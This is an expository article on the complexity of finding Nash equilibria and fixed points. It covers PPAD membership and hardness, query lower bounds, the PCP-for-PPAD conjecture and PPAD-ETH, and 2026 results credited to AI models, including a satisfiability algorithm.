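A reduction from satisfiability by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm illustrates why. Given a formula with n variables, each player names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause or a default action. If both players choose the default action, they are in equilibrium with a tiny payoff. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, there is another equilibrium, in which each player names the assignment's n true literals with equal probability and gets n − 1. Naming a variable gives a payoff of n, or 0 if the opponent names one of its literals. A player therefore gains by naming a variable whose literals the opponent names too rarely.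 Likewise, a player gains by naming a clause if the opponent too rarely names a literal that satisfies it. When the formula is unsatisfiable, these deviations rule out every equilibrium except the default one.

An equilibrium with total payoff at least 2(n − 1) therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If we instead ask for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, a solution always exists, but there is no obvious quick way to check that no other equilibrium has a higher one. An NP-hard problem of this kind cannot be in PPAD unless NP equals coNP, by the argument of Megiddo and Papadimitriou.

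With three or more players, some constrained versions are even harder. *Computing Exact Solutions of Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* (2019) lists them as complete for the existential theory of the reals, meaning they are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

In graphs where a node may have three neighbours, one known leaf also no longer guarantees a second. Papadimitriou reports an observation by Steve Bloch and Sam Buss that searching for a second leaf then becomes as hard as satisfiability.

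### Hypotheses that are hard to check

Many existence theorems hold only for inputs with a certain property. If nobody can efficiently check that property, the search problem is a promise problem, meaning that algorithms only have to work on inputs that have the property. Other inputs may have no solution, so the problem is not total and does not fit the definition of PPAD.

Papadimitriou's example is the linear complementarity problem, written here as y = Ax + b, where x and y are unknown nonnegative vectors. Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete in general. But if A is a P-matrix, there is exactly one solution, and Lemke's algorithm finds it. A matrix is a P-matrix if every submatrix formed from the same set of rows and columns has a positive determinant. A matrix with 100 rows has about 10³⁰ of these submatrices, and Papadimitriou knew of no polynomial-time test for the property.

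Papadimitriou therefore changed the task to finding either a solution or a submatrix of this kind whose determinant is zero or negative. With one row, for example, the equation might be y = ax − 1. If a = 2, the solution is x = 1/2 and y = 0. If a = −2, y is negative for every allowed x, so there is no solution, but a is itself a negative determinant and so counts as a violation. He proved that the revised problem is in PPAD, because every end of a path other than the known source gives either a solution or a violation. P-matrices have no violations, so for them the task is still to find a solution.

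This repair requires that violations be easy to check and that the membership proof yield one whenever it does not yield a solution. Both requirements are met in the reduction from fixed points to SPERNER, where the violations are pairs of points that violate the Lipschitz condition.

The positive-index problem assumes that the game is nondegenerate, but deciding whether a two-player game is nondegenerate is coNP-complete. In a degenerate game, the index may be undefined. For instance, if every payoff is 0, every profile is an equilibrium and none is isolated. Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore also accept any nonregular equilibrium as a solution, such as one where an unused strategy is a best reply.

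The proof changes the payoffs slightly to make the game nondegenerate and finds an equilibrium of index +1 in the new game. It then keeps the strategies used in that equilibrium and solves the equations for the original payoffs. If those strategies all still have positive probability and every other strategy is still worse, the result is a regular equilibrium of index +1. Otherwise, some unused strategy has become a best reply, so the equilibrium is nonregular, which also counts as an answer. The revised problem is total and remains PPADS-complete.

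This repair does not work for some promises. If the promise is that a formula is satisfiable, a violation would have to be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof only if NP equals coNP.

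## What does membership say about the difficulty of finding equilibria?

Membership in PPAD sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, but much easier problems are also members. For example, the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism assigns N rooms to N students. Each student gets one unit of artificial money and buys probability shares of rooms that add up to 1, and equilibrium prices make demand match supply. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm for the case in which each student's utilities take only two values. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) proves that three values are enough to make the problem PPAD-complete when the allowed error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The membership proof covers both cases, so the evidence that the second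 is harder comes from the hardness proof.

### From End of the Line to two-player games

A hardness proof turns the circuits S and P of End of the Line into an instance of another problem. Papadimitriou did this for 3D-SPERNER in 1994. His colouring gives most of a huge cube one background colour and draws the edges of the graph as thin tubes in the other colours. All four colours meet only where a path ends, so any solution gives an end of a path. Because paths in the plane may have to cross, the hardness of 2D-SPERNER remained open for twelve years, until Chen and Deng rerouted the paths to remove the crossings.

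The reduction from SPERNER to games uses payoffs that make the players carry out a calculation, each acting like a gate in a circuit. The game is large, each player has two strategies, and a player's probability of choosing the second one represents a number between 0 and 1. Each player's payoffs depend on only a few other players and are chosen so that, in every equilibrium, the player's number is a particular function of those players' numbers, such as their sum.

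Three of the players can represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. Other players compute the point's colour and use it to compute the direction in which a Brouwer function moves the point. The payoffs of the first three players are set so that, in equilibrium, the coordinates they represent equal the coordinates after the move. Every equilibrium of the game therefore encodes a fixed point of the function.

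A player who has to report which of two numbers is larger can give any answer when they are equal. To limit the resulting errors, Daskalakis and colleagues have the players compute the move at many neighbouring points and average the results. Only a few of those points can be close enough to a border for a comparison to go wrong.

The last step replaces these many players with a few "lawyers". Each lawyer chooses a client and a strategy for that client, and a side game similar to matching pennies makes the lawyers choose each of their clients with nearly equal probability. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou needed four lawyers in October 2005. Within weeks, Chen and Deng and, independently, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou reduced the number to three, and in December Chen and Deng reduced it to two. Payoffs in two-player games are linear, so in that case the circuit has to work without multiplying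 two computed numbers.

SPERNER and approximate Nash equilibrium therefore reduce to each other through End of the Line. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria of two-player games would yield one for finding panchromatic simplices in every dimension, and a polynomial-time algorithm for 2D-SPERNER would yield one for finding approximate equilibria of games with any number of players.

### Looking up colours one at a time

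Nobody has proved that these problems lack a polynomial-time algorithm, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Unconditional lower bounds exist for algorithms that can look up the colours of points they choose but cannot inspect the colouring circuit.

In the plane, such algorithms can use far fewer look-ups than the walk. For any region of the grid, the number of entrances minus exits on its boundary equals the number of sinks minus sources inside. An algorithm can therefore look up the colours along a line that cuts the region in two, keep a half whose entrances and exits do not balance, and repeat. On a grid with n points per side, this takes a small multiple of n look-ups, while the walk may pass through about n² triangles. Crescenzi and Silvestri proved that every deterministic algorithm needs at least a constant multiple of n look-ups. If n has 100 binary digits, that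 is still about 10³⁰ look-ups.

Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that finding Brouwer fixed points in high dimensions takes exponentially many look-ups. Their functions move almost every point in the same direction, and the exceptions lie near a long path that winds through the cube. A look-up far from the path shows only that the path does not pass there. Bernasconi and colleagues used this work to derive a bound for strong Sperner, in which each point has a label of +1 or −1 for every coordinate. For some positive constants c and M, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cd) look-ups on a d-dimensional grid with M points per side. The grid has only Mᵈ points, so no algorithm can improve on exhaustive search by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

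This bound applies no matter how much the algorithm computes between look-ups. For contraction maps, by contrast, Chen, Li and Yannakakis found an algorithm in 2024 that needs few look-ups but a lot of computing time.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues used the bound to settle a question about min-max optimisation. One player chooses a point x in a d-dimensional cube to make f(x, y) small, and the other chooses a point y in another d-dimensional cube to make it large. An ε-approximate stationary point is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, by changing their own variables. Such pairs correspond to approximate fixed points of the map that moves both players a step along the gradient, so finding one is in PPAD.

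A single player who minimises f can reach an approximately stationary point by taking such steps. Each step from a point that is not approximately stationary lowers f by at least a multiple of ε², and f is bounded below, so the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/ε². With two players, each can undo the other's progress. If f(x, y) = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), which is essentially matching pennies, the steps spiral away from the only stationary point, (1/2, 1/2). Bernasconi and colleagues proved that for general f, every algorithm must evaluate f or its gradient a number of times that is exponential in d, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d.

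Bernasconi and Castiglioni had recently shown that the problem is PPAD-hard, but their proof started from Pure-Circuit, where the whole circuit is part of the input and there is nothing to look up. Each node of a Pure-Circuit instance has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, which stands for "neither". The version that Bernasconi and colleagues use has two kinds of gate:

- A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0 and outputs 0 if either input is 1. In all other cases its output can be anything.
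- A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs. If its input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

The gates may form loops. Suppose a NOR gate has inputs u and v and output w, and a PURIFY gate has input w and outputs u and v. No assignment with w = 0 or w = 1 satisfies both gates, but w = ⊥, u = 0 and v = ⊥ does. Bernasconi and colleagues added a third kind of gate, which looks up a bit in a hidden table, and used it to look up the labels of a strong Sperner instance. The resulting circuit has at most about d³ gates, so the exponential bound still holds after the reduction.

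Look-up bounds do not settle the difficulty of SPERNER itself, because its input includes the colouring circuit.

### Constant error

The hardness result of Chen, Deng and Teng for two-player games requires an error that shrinks as the game grows. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a much faster algorithm for when the error ε is constant, all payoffs are between 0 and 1, and each player has N pure strategies. Their proof samples about (log N)/ε² pure strategies from each player's mixed strategy in an exact equilibrium. If each player now mixes equally over their sample, then with positive probability every pure strategy's expected payoff stays almost the same, so some pair of samples gives an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm doesn't need to know the exact equilibrium because it can try every pair of samples of this size, which takes time N^O((log N)/ε²).

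For constant ε, this running time is called quasi-polynomial. With N = 2²⁰, or about a million strategies, N^(log₂ N) is 2⁴⁰⁰, which is far too large to be practical but far smaller than 2ᴺ. If the constant-error problem were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Evidence that this version is hard must therefore rest on a stronger assumption.

Polynomial-time algorithms can achieve larger errors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best guaranteed error for two players fell from just above 0.3393 in 2008 to 1/3 and then, in 2026, to about 0.3095. For three players it is about 1/2. The guaranteed error gets closer to 1 as the number of players grows, and an error of 1 is worthless because every profile achieves it.

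Allowing a constant error does not help when a short input describes a game with thousands of players, because there are too many combinations of samples to try. In a graphical game with two strategies per player, a player who tosses a fair coin loses at most half the difference between the two payoffs, so if everyone does this, the result is a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos used Pure-Circuit to prove that finding an equilibrium with any smaller constant error is PPAD-hard.

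### When some of the gates may fail

Proofs of this kind often start from generalised circuits, whose gates do approximate arithmetic and may form loops. Finding values that satisfy every gate to within a small constant ε is PPAD-hard. But in some economic problems, small errors can add up and break a few gates completely. In an approximate Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium, each student may waste a little money on rooms they do not want. Together, N students can waste an amount proportional to εN, which is enough to break a constant fraction of the construction.

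In 2016, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates in the circuit problem to within ε. This PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is named after the PCP theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs, which implies that finding an assignment that satisfies all but a small constant fraction of a formula's clauses is NP-hard, even when the formula is known to be satisfiable.

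For years the conjecture was used only to prove conditional results, and some of these might not have needed it. Rubinstein, for example, managed without it for two-player games. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, April 2026) describes a natural problem that does need it. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on goods and have no other use for the money. The task is to find prices and an allocation at which all goods sell exactly and every buyer gets at least a fraction 1 − δ of the highest utility they could afford.

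This is possible in polynomial time for δ = 1/2, using an allocation that maximises the product of the buyers' utilities. Deligkas and colleagues proved that if the conjecture holds, the problem is PPAD-hard for some smaller constant δ, even if all budgets are equal and each buyer's utility for a good rises linearly up to a cap. Conversely, they proved that if the problem is PPAD-hard for some constant δ in a broad class of markets that includes the ones in their construction, the conjecture holds. The equivalence is surprising because the market problem's definition does not let any buyer or good fail completely.

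An unreleased OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the manuscript, published in October 2026, under the title *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*. According to Panageas and colleagues, this is the stronger, original form of the conjecture, which requires a quasilinear reduction: an instance of size n becomes a circuit no larger than n times a power of log n. Several hardness results no longer depend on an unproved conjecture:

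| Problem | What is PPAD-hard |
|---|---|
| Fisher markets | giving every buyer a fraction 1 − δ of their best utility, for some constant δ |
| Hylland–Zeckhauser markets | finding an equilibrium with a small constant error, even with only three utility values |
| Polymatrix games | finding strategies at which all but a small fraction of the players are near their best replies |
| Two-player stochastic games | finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow a mediator before hearing its advice |

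These problems are now known, without further assumptions, to be as hard as End of the Line, but how hard End of the Line is remains a separate question.

### Assuming that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time

Even if no polynomial-time algorithm solves End of the Line, an algorithm that takes time 2^√n might. The exponential-time assumption for PPAD, or PPAD-ETH, rules this out. Under this assumption, solving End of the Line takes time at least 2^(n/(log n)ᶜ) for some constant c, where n is the combined length of the descriptions of S and P.

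Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved in 2016 that two-player games need roughly N^(log N) time at some constant error, so the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is close to the best possible. An earlier argument, which also used PCP-for-PPAD, shows where the exponent log N comes from. It starts from a game with m players, each connected to only a few others, that is assumed to take time 2ᵐ to solve. In the new two-player game, each strategy names a group of about √m of the original players and a choice for each of them. By the birthday paradox, two random groups have a good chance of containing a connected pair, so the payoffs can be used to test whether the choices fit together. Ignoring logarithmic factors, N is about 2^√m, so m is about (log N)² and 2ᵐ is about N^(log N).

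Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, extended this to errors that shrink as the game grows. For such errors, the birthday argument gives an exponent of only (log N)/ε, while the algorithm's exponent is (log N)/ε². Golowich raised the lower bound to match the algorithm, up to small factors in the exponent, by using groups of unequal sizes. One player's groups contain about ε√m old players, while the other player's groups are much larger but allow only a short list of choices for each group. Both players then have about 2^(ε√m) strategies, so m is about (log N)²/ε², which gives the matching exponent.

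Golowich's theorem assumes both PCP-for-PPAD and PPAD-ETH. A reduction that squared the instance size would weaken a 2ⁿ lower bound to 2^√m for a game of size m. The reduction in OpenAI's theorem is quasilinear and avoids this loss, so Golowich's result now depends only on PPAD-ETH.

Assuming PPAD-ETH, Deng and colleagues proved that for every constant error below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium takes nearly quasi-polynomial time. Their reduction turns a game G into a larger game H whose players always have a low average payoff. If a profile of H does not lead to an approximate equilibrium of G, every player of H could get a payoff close to 1 by deviating, so at least one player would gain nearly 1. For any constant error below 1, a profile of H with that error must therefore lead to an approximate equilibrium of G, provided that H has enough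 players.

### Does the new satisfiability algorithm refute PPAD-ETH?

PPAD-ETH is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's model disproved in October 2026. The hypothesis was that deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables per clause is satisfiable takes time at least 2^(cn), for some positive constant c. The new algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and even counts the satisfying assignments. For a formula with m clauses, the blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as

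(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to disprove the hypothesis. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another such algorithm with a computer-checked proof.

We can write End of the Line as a satisfiability problem. The formula has a variable for each bit of the unknown string x and for each gate in the circuits that compute P(S(x)) and S(P(x)). A few short clauses force each gate's variable to have the right value. For example, w equals "u and v" exactly when these three clauses hold: "u or not w", "v or not w", and "w or not u or not v". A few more gates check whether x is a valid answer. The number of variables is at most a constant multiple of n, the length of the descriptions of S and P.

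This formula is always satisfiable, so the task is to find a satisfying assignment. We set the first bit of x to 0 and run the algorithm to check whether the formula is still satisfiable, changing the bit to 1 if it is not. Repeating this for each remaining bit finds x in at most n runs, so End of the Line can be solved in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

This is not fast enough to refute PPAD-ETH. The assumption allows the exponent to be as small as n/(log n)ᶜ for some constant c, and the new exponent is larger than n/log n. Refuting it would require an exponent that eventually falls below n/(log n)ᶜ for every constant c, such as n^0.99. Deng and colleagues conclude that the new algorithms do not directly contradict the assumption. A stricter version that required time 2^(cn) would now be false, but the lower bounds for equilibria do not depend on it.

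The algorithm also has no practical effect on the search for equilibria. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Even for larger inputs, it improves on a direct search for x only when the circuits are very small. If x has k bits, trying every string takes about 2ᵏ evaluations of the circuits, however many gates they have. The new algorithm's bound depends on the number of gates, and with k log k gates it is already worse than 2ᵏ. Computational Complexity notes a similar limitation for the travelling salesman problem, where the translation into satisfiability adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement.
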